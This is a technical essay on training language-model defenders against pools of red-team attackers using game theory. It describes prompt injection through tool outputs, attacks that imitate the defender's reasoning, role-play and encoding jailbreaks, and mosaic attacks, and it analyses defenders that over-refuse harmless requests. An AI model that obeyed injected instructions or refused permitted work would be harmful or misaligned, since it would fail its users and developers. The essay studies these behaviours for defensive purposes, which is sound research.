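$$\pi^{t+1} = (1-\alpha_{t+1})\,\pi^{t} + \alpha_{t+1}\Big(\text{BR}_{\tau_t}(\pi_{-}^{t}) + Y_{t+1}\Big).$$

Here $\pi^t$ is one side's mixture after $t$ iterations and $\pi_-^t$ is the other side's. $\text{BR}_{\tau_t}$ is the best response when the diversity bonus has weight $\tau_t$, $Y_{t+1}$ is the error in that iteration, and $\alpha_{t+1}$ is the new response's share of the new mixture. The mixtures converge to an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game if the diversity term is concave, the bonus shrinks to zero, and the errors average out. The proof relies on a theorem by David Leslie and Edmund Collins about a generalised form of fictitious play.

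Uniform weights over a growing pool follow this rule with $\alpha_{t+1} = 1/(t+2)$, as in fictitious play. Nash weights do not, because the solver may move all the weight to different models each time it runs. The proposition therefore applies to GRTS with uniform weights. For Nash weights, the relevant argument is the one for double oracle, which requires the loop to continue until neither side can improve.

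The theorem needs the diversity bonus to be concave as a function of the mixture of strategies, and this is only partly established. Concavity means that mixing two strategies gives at least the average of their bonuses, which keeps the best response from changing abruptly when the opponent changes slightly. An early version of the paper proves that the bonus is concave as a function of the similarity matrix, but this implies concavity in the mixture only if the matrix changes linearly with the mixture. The latest version includes concavity as an assumption in the proposition.

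The bonus must also shrink to zero, because an attacker rewarded for variety will give up some success to get that reward. If the bonus ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.1, the attacker may give up as much as 0.1 points of payoff. With a constant weight, training can at best settle near an equilibrium, at a distance that depends on the weight. The published settings include no schedule for reducing the weight.

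Near-exact best responses are the hardest condition to meet. The proof allows bounded errors that average zero given everything that has happened so far, since these average out as the loop repeats. PPO's errors probably won't average out, because an attacker that settles on one trick misses the same alternatives every time. The next attacker starts from the same model and uses the same method, so it will probably miss them too.

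The step sizes are a smaller problem. The proposition requires only that $\alpha_t$ shrink faster than $1/\log t$, which is not quite enough. Step sizes of $1/t^2$ satisfy this condition, but they shrink so fast that the mixture could stop moving before it reaches an equilibrium. The original theorem also requires the step sizes to sum to infinity, and those of uniform sampling do.

Even if all these conditions held, the proposition would guarantee convergence only as the number of iterations goes to infinity, and Ma and colleagues ran 15. The proposition doesn't bound how far the mixtures might be from equilibrium after that many.

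## Whether attackers form a ranking or a cycle

Ma and colleagues justify their pool by claiming that red-teaming has the same cyclic structure as many competitive games, so solving it takes a population of models. If they are right, mixing weights matter. But if each new attacker is stronger than the last, a developer can train on the newest one without filling in a payoff table.

### Rankings, specialists and cycles

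The invented table below shows a pure ranking. Its attackers and defenders come from three successive rounds of training, and the entries are attack success rates in percent.

| Attacker | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| A2 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| A3 | 70 | 50 | 40 |

A3 is the best attack on every defender and D3 is the best defence against every attacker, so the Nash equilibrium puts all the weight on these two. Latest-opponent training selects the same pair without a game solver. Uniform sampling would use two-thirds of the next defender's training on weaker attacks.

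The role-play and encoding attacks from the first section form a cycle instead, and their equilibrium gives weight to both. The cycle would break if encoding succeeded 40% of the time against D2 instead of 20%. Role-play would still be the better attack against D2 (50% to 40%) and encoding the better attack against D1 (30% to 10%), but D1 would now be the better defender against both attacks, so the equilibrium would be encoding against D1.

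Specialists like these can still justify training on a mixture, because a successor trained only on encoding might lose D1's resistance to role-play. No table of existing defenders can rule this out. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) makes the general point that an agent that seems beaten may belong to a cycle nobody has fully observed, just as rock seems to rank below paper in a pool without scissors.

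Latest-opponent training assumes that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats everything before it. That assumption works well enough in chess and Go. Balduzzi and colleagues tested two strongly cyclic games, in which players divide limited resources between contested areas or customers. In both games, the final self-play agent did worse than the pools built by three versions of PSRO. When they kept every self-play agent, the gap narrowed in one game, and self-play did slightly better than two of the three PSRO versions in the other. Much of PSRO's advantage therefore came simply from keeping old agents.

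### Splitting a table into two parts

For games in which both players have the same role, the 2019 paper gives a way to separate the ranking from the rest. Let $A_{ij}$ be the margin by which agent $i$ beats agent $j$, and let the rating $r_i$ be agent $i$'s average margin against the whole pool. Then

$$A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}.$$

The difference in ratings is the ranking part. What remains, $C_{ij}$, is the cyclic part, in which every agent's wins and losses cancel out.

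Balduzzi and colleagues leave out games with two different roles, which are harder to analyse. The split itself carries over without much trouble. In a red-team table, write

$$M_{ij} = \mu + a_i - d_j + c_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the whole table, $a_i$ is how far attacker $i$'s average lies above $\mu$, and $d_j$ is how far defender $j$'s average lies below it. The remainder $c_{ij}$ is whatever those averages fail to predict, and it adds up to zero along every row and column.

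To see that this is the same split, pair each attacker with a defender to make one combined player, and let two combined players meet twice, swapping roles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, treat turn-based games this way. When the player with attacker $i$ and defender $j$ meets the player with attacker $k$ and defender $l$, the margin is

$$M_{il} - M_{kj} = (a_i + d_j) - (a_k + d_l) + (c_{il} - c_{kj}).$$

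A combined player's rating is the strength of its attacker plus the strength of its defender, and the $c$ terms make up the cyclic part.

On the invented table from the first section, the averages predict the following.

| Attacker | D1, measured | D1, predicted | D2, measured | D2, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 10 | 24.5 | 50 | 35.5 |
| Encoding | 30 | 19.5 | 20 | 30.5 |
| Plain request | 5 | 1 | 8 | 12 |

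Differences between attackers account for 42% of the variation, measured by squared distance from the overall average. Differences between defenders account for 12%, and the remainder is 46%. In the ranking table above, the remainder is zero.

A large remainder does not prove that there is a cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show why in *On the Limitations of Elo*, using a family of three-player games. Suppose player 1 beats both of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. The players form a perfect ranking of 1, 2, 3. But player 2 has a higher average win rate than player 1, 70% to 55%, so ratings based on averages put player 2 on top. Subtracting those ratings leaves a remainder in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each by 15 percentage points, even though player 3 loses to both of the others in the original game. The Elo ratings used in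 chess also put player 2 on top.

Bertrand and colleagues propose a different split for games with a single role. They convert win rates to log-odds and break the table into simple components, each defined by two scores per player instead of one. Apart from borderline cases, every component is entirely a ranking or a cycle, and at most one is a ranking. If the largest component is a ranking, they call the game mainly transitive, meaning its results mostly follow one order.

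Attack success rates are prone to false remainders because they cannot fall below zero. Against a very strong defender, every attacker's success rate is close to zero, so the rates cannot differ as much as the attackers' averages predict.

### Counting loops

A more direct test is to look for cycles. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counts the three-way cycles that pass through each strategy. Attackers never play each other, so the shortest cycle in a red-team table involves two attackers and two defenders. Their results form a two-by-two block, which contains a cycle when both numbers on one diagonal are higher than both numbers on the other. The invented table has three of these blocks, one for each pair of attackers, and only the block for role-play and encoding contains a cycle.

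Measurement error can also produce loops. If the four true success rates were equal, the two highest measurements would still fall on the same diagonal one time in three. A loop is convincing only when the gap between the diagonals is larger than the error in the measurements.

This test works on Yun and colleagues' grid from the first section if the untuned model is left out. Every pair of their three simpler methods, REINFORCE, PPO + Novelty and GFlowNet, forms a loop, so all three are specialists. For example, PPO + Novelty attacks never succeed against the defender tuned on them but succeed 16.4% of the time against the defender tuned on GFlowNet attacks. GFlowNet attacks succeed 2.1% of the time against their own defender and 39.2% of the time against the PPO + Novelty defender.

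The top of the table is close to a ranking, with Active Attacks, the fourth method, above the cycles among the other three. Its attacker is the strongest against the other three defenders, and its defender keeps every attacker's success rate below 1%. Nash weights reflect this order poorly. They put about 99% of the attack weight on PPO + Novelty because it beats the best defender 0.7% of the time, while Active Attacks does so only 0.4% of the time.

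### The spinning top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues think that most games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height is a strategy's overall strength, and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of about that strength. Very weak strategies lose to nearly everything and very strong ones beat nearly everything, so strategies at both ends form a ranking and the top is narrow there. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play form cycles because each beats some rivals and loses to others.

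*Nash clustering* measures the width. It solves the table for its Nash equilibrium and groups the strategies with positive weight into the first cluster. It then removes them and repeats the process on the remaining strategies until none are left. A pure ranking gives clusters of one strategy each, and rock-paper-scissors gives a single cluster of three.

To test the idea, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by varying a search program's random seed and how far ahead it looked. They added players that tried to lose, so that the sample would include the weakest play. The real games, including Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board, had the predicted shape, but Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, had clusters that kept growing as the players got stronger.

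How large a pool needs to be depends on whether its players form a ranking or a cycle. In one experiment, each new player had to beat the current pool on average and then replaced its oldest member. To make the test hard, the new player was always the weakest one that qualified. Small pools kept cycling through the same strategies, but nearly all pools above a certain size reached the strongest ones. A pool of one was enough when the game was a pure ranking, but no pool was large enough when it was purely cyclic.

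Two later studies looked at games between people. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* found the spinning top in records from two online chess servers, where no cluster was much larger than 50. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Three-way cycles there were most common among strategies with average win rates between 40% and 60%.

Arithmetic explains part of that last pattern. A strategy that beats $w$ others and loses to $l$ can be in at most $w \times l$ three-way cycles. With 100 rivals, the maximum is 2,500 cycles for an even record, 900 for 90 wins and 10 losses, and zero for a perfect record. Cycle counts will therefore tend to be highest at middling win rates in any game. Nash clusters, which both studies also used, do not have this built-in limit.

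#### Does red-teaming fit?

Ma and colleagues say they have verified the spinning top for red-teaming. Their evidence is how the standard deviation and variance of the payoffs changed during training. These are one measurement, since the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Presumably they interpret a rise followed by a fall as the top widening and then narrowing.

Variance measures how much payoffs differ, and they can differ without forming a cycle. If an attack succeeds with probability $s$, the variance of its outcome is $s(1-s)$, which is 0.09 when $s$ is 90%, 0.25 when $s$ is 50% and 0.09 again when $s$ is 10%. As a defender steadily lowers the attack's success rate from 90% to 10%, the variance therefore rises and then falls, even though every version of the defender is better than the last. Rock-paper-scissors is a pure cycle, yet its variance never changes. Ma and colleagues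 used toxicity scores instead of yes-or-no outcomes, but the variance of scores can also rise and then fall as replies go from mostly harmful to mostly safe.

Training time is also a questionable proxy for height, because Czarnecki and colleagues compared strategies of different strengths within one large sample, whereas a variance curve follows one pool as its members change. Ma and colleagues' payoff table would allow a proper test. Its 16 attackers and 16 defenders give 14,400 blocks to check for loops, or 256 combined players to sort into Nash clusters.

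Even a positive result would not show that a developer needs a large pool. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that a good starting point, such as training on human play, puts an agent high on the spinning top, where there are fewer cycles. A red-team attacker that starts as a capable language model may skip much of the wide middle. The small model that Ma and colleagues used is less likely to do so.

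### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, is the largest test so far of whether attackers keep getting stronger. It mostly uses *prompt injection*, in which the attacker places instructions in something the defender will read, such as a web page, an email or a low-priority message, and tries to get the defender to obey them. Wallace and colleagues also trained it on jailbreaks, but less.

Attacker and defenders are separate models that learn together. Each step of training runs as follows.

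1. Draw a task and a defender.
2. Choose the place where the attacker may insert text, usually the output of a tool, and the harmful action it must bring about.
3. Let the attacker try out drafts on that defender and then submit one attack.
4. Give the attacker no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on with its task.
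6. Reward the attacker if the harmful action happens, and the defender for finishing its original task without it.
7. Update the models by reinforcement learning.

The third step matters for the payoff table because the attacker can adapt to each defender before committing to an attack. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an untrained attacker did better by revising drafts in response to the defender than by making independent attempts.

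In smaller runs, the defender had to obey a high-priority instruction despite a conflicting message. The attack success rate repeatedly fell and recovered as the defender learned to block one strategy and the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override the instructions came early, and more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later. Defenders trained this way improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against attackers that did not learn.

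#### The checkpoint table

A dip followed by a recovery could mean either progress or a cycle. Wallace and colleagues tested this by saving both models at intervals and playing attackers from each stage against defenders from earlier and later stages. Later attackers were "nearly monotonically better at breaking all defender checkpoints", while early attackers were weak. In a cycle, the last attackers would have become worse at breaking some of the early defenders.

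This table supports a ranking of attackers. With a clean ranking, the Nash weights would all go to the last attacker, so solving the game would give the same answer as latest-opponent training. But the word "nearly" leaves room for exceptions, and all the attackers came from one run on one type of task. Each attacker also continues from the one before, so it starts with its predecessor's abilities. Attackers that start afresh each time, as in the Gamified Red-teaming Solver, have more room to specialise.

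The ranking also seems to depend on whether the defender learns too. When only the attacker trained, it became good at breaking the defender it trained against but worse against unfamiliar ones. Attackers trained this way were also more likely to settle on a few strategies.

#### One defender or many

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often narrowed to one class of attack, even though the defender was also learning. Wallace and colleagues had more success keeping the attacks varied with many defenders, especially defenders robust to different types of attack, because no single trick worked on all of them.

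The pool here consists of defenders, so the developer chooses the weights $q_j$ on the columns of the payoff table, not the weights $p_i$ on the rows. It therefore matters whether the *defenders* form a ranking. If one defender were hardest to break in every way, the attacker could train on that one alone.

To test this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Successful attacks often failed to transfer, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacker had learned to find each defender's particular weaknesses.

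Some attacks would fail to transfer even in a ranking, because an attack that breaks a weak defender may fail against a stronger one. Specialisation requires that attacks on defender X fail against defender Y and attacks on Y fail against X. A defender's age clearly makes some difference. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on older GPT-5 models, some succeeded nearly twice as often. The attacker's narrowing when it faced one defender is better evidence that defenders differ in kind, since adding opponents changed what the attacker learned.

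The two tables are compatible because each row in the checkpoint table is an attacker that can study its opponent and choose a suitable attack, while each row in the transfer test is a fixed piece of text. A developer with a list of fixed attacks or styles needs to mix them because each is a specialist. If one attacker has learned to choose among those attacks, the developer may need only its newest version, because the model already does the mixing.

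GPT-Red shows that a varied pool of defenders can work at a very large scale, but it isn't evidence for equilibrium weights. Each step samples a defender, but the paper doesn't give the probabilities or describe using a payoff table to set them. It also isn't entirely clear which defenders were learning, because the paper describes them as training alongside the attacker but lists past models up to GPT-5.5 for the final run.

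#### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the half of GPT-Red's attacks on tool outputs and files that had succeeded least often, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also withheld some datasets and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model edits and runs software. GPT-5.6's robustness rose above 50% on all the withheld material and reached 89% at best.

GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 public competition and could test drafts on the model, but fewer than 4% of its attacks succeeded. The attacks that people had written for that competition all failed. One had appeared to succeed, but a manual check overturned that result. Resistance to attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning changed most, rising from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

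These are strong results, particularly on the withheld domains. They don't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways and models since GPT-5.2 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. The figure of under 4% also comes from the attacker that supplied the training data. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test and would add the most important row to the table. If it broke GPT-5.6 but did worse than GPT-Red against older models, the ranking would have started to turn into a cycle.

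### Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play

GPT-Red's attacker and defenders have separate weights, whereas in Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues, one model plays both roles. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that sharing weights stops the attacker from becoming a serious opponent. If so, later attackers need not be stronger than earlier ones, and there may be no ranking for latest-opponent training to move up.

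Their argument concerns what happens when one update changes both players. Let $g_D$ be the change in the weights that would most improve the defender's replies, and $g_A$ the change that would most improve the attacker's prompts. After a step of size $\eta$ in the direction $g_D$, the shared weights also produce different attacks. To a first approximation, this side effect changes the attacker's reward by

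$$\eta\, g_A \cdot g_D.$$

If the two directions conflict, the product is negative and every improvement in defence makes the attacks worse. La Malfa and colleagues expect the model to settle into *self-consistency*, in which it writes attacks that suit its own defences and neither role improves much. They also say the model learns to avoid prompts it already resists. This part of their argument is weaker, because any attacker trained by reinforcement learning drops attacks that fail, whether or not it shares weights with the defender. The outcome depends on the sign of the product, which the formula does not determine.

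Their remedy, *Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play* (ABS), freezes the original model and trains two small sets of additional weights (LoRA adapters), one for each role. Updating one adapter leaves the other unchanged, so the side effect disappears. The adapters increase the model's size by about 1% to 3%.

La Malfa and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5 chat models, using 100 harmful requests and GPT-5.4 as the judge. Each attacker faced the original model and the other method's defender. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

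| Model size | Attacker | Original model | Self-RedTeam defender | ABS defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Self-RedTeam | 18 | not given | 6 |
| 3 billion | ABS | 35 | 17 | not given |
| 7 billion | Self-RedTeam | 9 | not given | 6 |
| 7 billion | ABS | 24 | 18 | not given |

The column for the original model compares the attackers most directly, because both face the same opponent. ABS attackers succeed about twice as often at the smaller size and nearly three times as often at the larger one. With 100 requests, gaps of 15 to 17 points are unlikely to be due to which requests were sampled, but they could be due to chance differences between training runs.

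It is less certain whether self-consistency caused the gap. Unlike Self-RedTeam, ABS separates the roles and trains adapters instead of the full model. Training one shared adapter, or two full models, would distinguish the effects of these two differences. At the smaller size, Self-RedTeam's attacker often failed in a more basic way, by writing advice on how to improve a prompt instead of an attack. ABS attacks were also much longer, averaging 233 tokens compared with Self-RedTeam's 59 at the smaller size, and 251 compared with 90 at the larger one.

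Stronger attackers did not reliably produce stronger defenders. On HarmBench, attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter ABS defender and 15.6% of the time against Self-RedTeam's. At 7 billion parameters the rate was 15.6% for both defenders, and at 14 billion it was 9.3% for ABS and 5.6% for Self-RedTeam. ABS did better at all three sizes on the human-written jailbreaks in DAN, but its lead shrank from 28 points at 3 billion parameters to 4 at 7 billion and 2 at 14 billion.

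The cross-play results don't settle whether the attackers form a ranking or a cycle, because they omit each attacker's success rate against its own defender. The entries they do include suggest a ranking with ABS on top. At 3 billion parameters, the two attackers and two trained defenders form a cycle if each defender holds its own attacker's success rate below 6%. This is quite possible, because each defender trained against that attacker, and Yun and colleagues' simpler methods showed the same pattern. If both missing rates were 2%, the Nash equilibrium would give Self-RedTeam's attacker 79% of the weight, even though it is weaker than the ABS attacker against the original model. If the ABS attacker beat its own defender 10% of the time, and Self-RedTeam's attacker beat its own less than 17% of the time, the ABS attacker would be stronger against every model and would get all the weight.

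## The case for equilibrium weights, premise by premise

The argument for training a defender on Nash weights has four premises:

1. A defender has to trade off one attacker against another, so the weights affect what it learns.
2. The game is zero-sum, and its payoff captures everything the developer cares about.
3. The developer should prepare for the worst mixture of the attackers in the pool.
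4. The attackers in the pool stand in for attackers that nobody has seen yet.

No other mixture of the pool guarantees the attackers a higher success rate against the existing defenders than the Nash weights do. If all four premises hold, the next defender should train on those weights.

### Trade-offs between attackers

A language model reads a message before replying to it, so a single model could answer role-play as D1 does and encoding as D2 does. The choice of weights looks important in the invented table because D1 is weak against encoding and D2 is weak against role-play, but this single model would have neither weakness. Attack success rates against it would be 10% for role-play, 20% for encoding and 5% for plain requests, so it would match or beat both D1 and D2 against every attacker. Its worst rate would be 20%, compared with 26% for the equilibrium mixture of D1 and D2.

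The general version of this objection takes one line of algebra. Let $A_i(x)$ be the probability that attacker $i$ writes prompt $x$, and let $\ell(x,y)$ measure how bad reply $y$ is. A defender $\pi$ that trains on weights $p$ minimises

$$\sum_i p_i \sum_x A_i(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\ell(x,y) \;=\; \sum_x m(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\ell(x,y), \qquad m(x)=\sum_i p_iA_i(x).$$

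Every prompt has its own term in the sum on the right, and the weights affect only that term's multiplier, $m(x)$. Multiplying a term by a positive number doesn't change which reply minimises it. A defender that can choose its reply to each prompt separately therefore has the same optimum under any weights that give every attacker positive weight, so uniform sampling would work as well as Nash weights.

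Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, build their training method around this kind of defender. They require a *pointwise best response*, which earns the highest possible expected reward on every prompt:

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x) \in \arg\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_D(x,y)\big] \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If the attacker also does as well as it can against this defender, the pair is a *subgame perfect* equilibrium. Unlike an ordinary Nash equilibrium, it rules out mediocre replies to prompts that the attacker has no reason to send.

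Wen and colleagues call a reply unsafe if its reward is negative, and they assume that every prompt has some safe reply, such as a refusal. The best reply to a prompt must earn at least as much as that safe reply. A defender that sometimes gave a worse reply would lower its own average, so a pointwise best response never does. Every reply it might give is therefore safe, whichever attacker wrote the prompt. (Liu and colleagues prove a related theorem for ordinary Nash equilibria.)

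Under the rewards used in the experiments, the defender's best reply depends on the request and not on how often it appears. The defender receives 1.5 for refusing a harmful request and −1.5 for answering it harmfully. It receives 1.5 for answering a harmless request safely and 0.5 for refusing it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reaches the same conclusion about frequency for an idealised defender that stores a separate set of reply probabilities for every prompt.

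Real defenders produce all their replies from one set of weights and train for a limited time. Wen and colleagues, for instance, stopped after 200 steps. Suppose role-play and encoding attacks each succeed 50% of the time against the only existing defender. Role-play's success rate halves with every 1,000 dialogues used to train against it, and encoding's with every 3,000. The developer can use at most 10,000 dialogues in total.

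| Share of dialogues on role-play | Role-play succeeds (%) | Encoding succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 15.7 |
| 25% | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Moving a quarter of the dialogues from role-play to encoding nearly halves the worst rate. With 100,000 dialogues, an even split would bring both rates practically to zero, so the choice of split would no longer matter.

This supports the claim that weights matter, but it doesn't show that Nash weights are the right ones. The payoff table in this example has one column, with 50% in both rows, so every mixture of the two attacks is an equilibrium. The best split depends on how quickly the defender learns each attack, which isn't in the table. A larger table may give some indirect evidence of this, since an attack that keeps beating defenders trained on it is probably hard to learn.

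A defender that sees only part of a conversation also faces a trade-off between blocking attacks and helping harmless users, which unlimited training would not remove. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study *mosaic attacks*, in which an attacker splits a harmful goal into innocuous questions spread over a conversation. The same question can be harmless in one conversation and complete the attack in another. They prove that a defender that sees only the current message cannot block every such attack and still help the harmless user. Showing it a fixed number of recent messages does not solve the problem in general, because the important clue may have come earlier.

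In this situation frequencies do change the best reply. Suppose a share $a$ of the people who send a certain question are attackers, answering an ordinary user is worth $h$, and answering an attacker costs $c$. The defender should answer only if

$$(1-a)\,h > a\,c.$$

If $c$ is 20 times $h$, the threshold is $a = 1/21$, or just under 5%. Giving more weight to an attacker that relies on such questions raises $a$ and can make the defender switch from answering to refusing. Guarding against one attacker then leaves less room to guard against the others, because ordinary users will tolerate only so many refusals. But $a$ also depends on the number of ordinary users, which a table of attack success rates does not include.

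### The defender that refuses everything

A table of attack success rates counts only unsafe replies, so a defender that refuses every request forms a Nash equilibrium with any attack weights, as with the Gamified Red-teaming Solver. La Malfa and colleagues prove the same for mosaic attacks, provided that a conversation made up entirely of refusals is never harmful. Constant refusal then gives the defender the highest possible payoff against every attacker, and no attacker gains by changing strategy.

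As a result, the solver's answer becomes meaningless as a set of mixing weights. Adding a defender that always refuses to the invented table adds a column of zeros, so the value of the game falls to zero and every set of attack weights is part of an equilibrium, including one that puts everything on plain requests. If this defender fails once in 1,000 role-play attempts and never against other attacks, the Nash weights put everything on role-play. The next defender would train only on role-play because of a 0.1% failure rate, even though encoding still beats D1 30% of the time.

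The usual fix is to add harmless requests and count refusing them as a failure. Liu and colleagues also reward the attacker for each of these refusals, so this part of the game stays zero-sum. Harmless requests add one row to the payoff table, shown last below with invented refusal rates.

| Attacker | D1 | D2 | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Encoding | 30 | 20 | 0 |
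| Plain request | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Harmless request | 6 | 4 | 100 |

The equilibrium now puts about 17% of the attack weight on role-play, 62% on encoding and 22% on harmless requests. The defenders' mixture still includes the defender that always refuses, with a weight of 17%.

These figures treat refusing a harmless request as being as bad as answering a harmful one. If the developer considers it a tenth as bad and divides the last row by ten, the weight on harmless requests rises to 73%, because it takes more of them to make constant refusal unattractive. Even so, the defender that always refuses now gets 72% of the defenders' mixture. The equilibrium depends heavily on the relative penalty for these two errors, which the developer has to choose because no solver can compute it from the table.

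Developers have set the share of harmless requests by hand. Liu et al. and Wen et al. each use harmless requests for half of their starting set. Bullwinkel et al. use them for half of each defender training batch and give safety and helpfulness equal weight in the reward. Tava trained the defender on up to 64 successful attacks and 32 harmless requests per round. In Tava's three runs, refusals of harmless requests rose by 3.6, 0 and 1.8 percentage points.

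A payoff that leaves out helpfulness can be misleading, as an experiment by Wen and colleagues shows. They trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter defender on plain harmful requests, with no attacker to rewrite them, and another with their full method. On a set of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against the first version and 19.8% against the second, so the first looks better if only attack success is counted. But it answered only 49.6% of harmless requests phrased like attacks, while the second answered 96.8% and the original model 99.2%. Testing with plainly worded harmless requests would not have revealed the problem, because the first version answered 99.6% of those.

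Training against an attacker does not always prevent this. La Malfa and colleagues trained attackers and defenders on mosaic conversations, using both harmful and harmless starting requests. On the WildJailbreak test set, their Qwen defender cut the attack success rate from 15.4% to 7.3%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. Their Gemma defender cut the attack success rate from 42.1% to 36.2%, but its refusals rose from 0.1% to 10.6%, though that refusal rate varied a lot between checkpoints. For most products, lowering attack success by about six points is not worth about ten points of extra refusals, yet the result would look like an improvement if only attack success rates were reported.

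La Malfa and colleagues propose a stricter formulation, which treats safety as a requirement and then maximises helpfulness:

$$\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{D}_0}\; \min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}\big[B(\omega,\pi)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the set of defenders that never fail against any attacker, $\omega$ is a type of harmless user and $B$ is how much the defender helps that user. Constant refusal has a helpfulness of zero, so it loses to any defender in $\mathcal{D}_0$ that helps every type of user at least a little. No current language model is known to belong to $\mathcal{D}_0$, so a practical version would have to allow some small failure rate.

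*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* gives each side its own reward, and Wallace and colleagues reward the defender for finishing its original task. These rewards describe the developer's aims better, but the game is no longer zero-sum, so the linear program for Nash weights does not apply. A developer who wants to keep the solver can instead include refusals as rows of a zero-sum table and accept that the size of their penalty is a judgement.

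### Ordinary traffic and the worst case

Training on Nash weights prepares a defender for an opponent who knows the defenders' weaknesses, but most people who misuse a model don't know them. Suppose a developer's logs show that 70% of harmful messages are plain requests, 25% are role-play and 5% are encoded. The table below compares the three invented defenders on this traffic and against the attack that works best on each. D3 trained on the Nash weights of 0.2 role-play and 0.8 encoding.

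| Defender | Average on ordinary traffic (%) | Best attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 7.5 | 30 |
| D2 | 19.1 | 50 |
| D3 | 10.0 | 11 |

Equilibrium training gives D3 by far the best worst case, but it also makes D3 produce slightly more unsafe replies than D1 on ordinary traffic, which is the traffic the product receives.

But traffic changes when the defender changes. People share jailbreaks that work, and a determined attacker will try encoding even if it is rare in the logs. If a fraction $\alpha$ of attackers always use the best attack and the rest keep their habits, D1's failure rate is $7.5 + 22.5\alpha$ and D3's is $10 + \alpha$, so D3 is better once $\alpha$ exceeds about 12%. If a single success could do great damage, the developer should care about the worst case even when $\alpha$ is much smaller.

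La Malfa and colleagues give an extreme example of why a good average is not enough. A safety monitor labels every conversation safe, and only one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, so the monitor is right 99.99% of the time. But an attacker who knows the dangerous sequence of messages can send it and succeed every time. They prove that such a gap between average and worst-case performance can exist however small the average error is.

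#### How a zero weight lets a defender forget

Nash weights are a problem even for a developer who cares only about the worst case. They are the worst mixture for D1 and D2, the defenders already in the table, but the defender that trains on them, D3, is new. Plain requests get no weight because role-play does better against both old defenders, and that comparison doesn't measure how well D3 will handle plain requests after training.

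If $\theta$ stands for D3's parameters and $s(\theta)$ for an attack's success rate, training tries to lower

$$0.2\,s_{\text{role-play}}(\theta) + 0.8\,s_{\text{encoding}}(\theta) + 0\cdot s_{\text{plain}}(\theta).$$

The last term is zero whatever the defender does, so the objective doesn't penalize an update that improves resistance to encoding but makes the defender worse at refusing plain requests. D3 was in fact worse at refusing them than D1 and D2. Plain requests return to training with the next equilibrium, but by then the developer has paid for a whole training run and may have released D3.

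A minimum weight closes this gap. Under the equilibrium weights with the 0.133 floor from the earlier projected replicator dynamics example, D3 averages 7.0%. If plain requests started to succeed every time, the average would rise to 18.8%, and training would push it back down.

The floor must be fairly high to guarantee much. An attack's success rate can be as high as the average divided by the floor. If the average is 2%, guaranteeing that no attack succeeds more than 20% of the time takes a floor of 10%, which allows at most ten attackers. In a larger pool, a lower floor can still keep old attacks in the training data, but the developer has to test them separately instead of relying on the bound.

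Liu and colleagues use a fixed weight of this kind. They pass half of the harmful requests to the attacker for rewriting and send the other half to the defender unchanged. The success rate of plain HarmBench requests against their 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender fell from 16.3% to 4.4%. This drop is consistent with the fixed weight preventing forgetting, but it could also have happened without the fixed weight.

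The *MAGIC* results suggest that learning to recognise disguised harmful requests also helps a defender recognise plain ones. Wen and colleagues have the attacker rewrite every request, so their defender never trains on a deliberately plain one. Even so, the success rate of plain HarmBench requests fell from 25.0% to 1.9%, as judged by Qwen3Guard, which also supplied the training reward. In a separate test judged by GPT-4o, the success rate of unrevised requests fell from 25.6% to 13.4%. The two tests may differ in more than the judge.

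Resistance to plain requests may therefore be the least likely to suffer when an attack gets zero weight. Resistance to an attack that has less in common with the rest of the pool would be at more risk. La Malfa and colleagues' results contain one hint of this kind of damage. Their Qwen defender reduced the overall attack success rate on AdvBench from 22.4% to 7.1%, but the rate rose from 6% to 18% for requests about drugs and other substances. AdvBench has only 520 requests, divided here into eight topics, so the rise may rest on a few requests, and a zero weight was not necessarily the cause. The result does show that the average success rate can fall sharply while the rate for one kind of request rises. A direct test of forgetting would train a defender on several attacks, remove one from the mixture and measure that attack's success rate again after further training.

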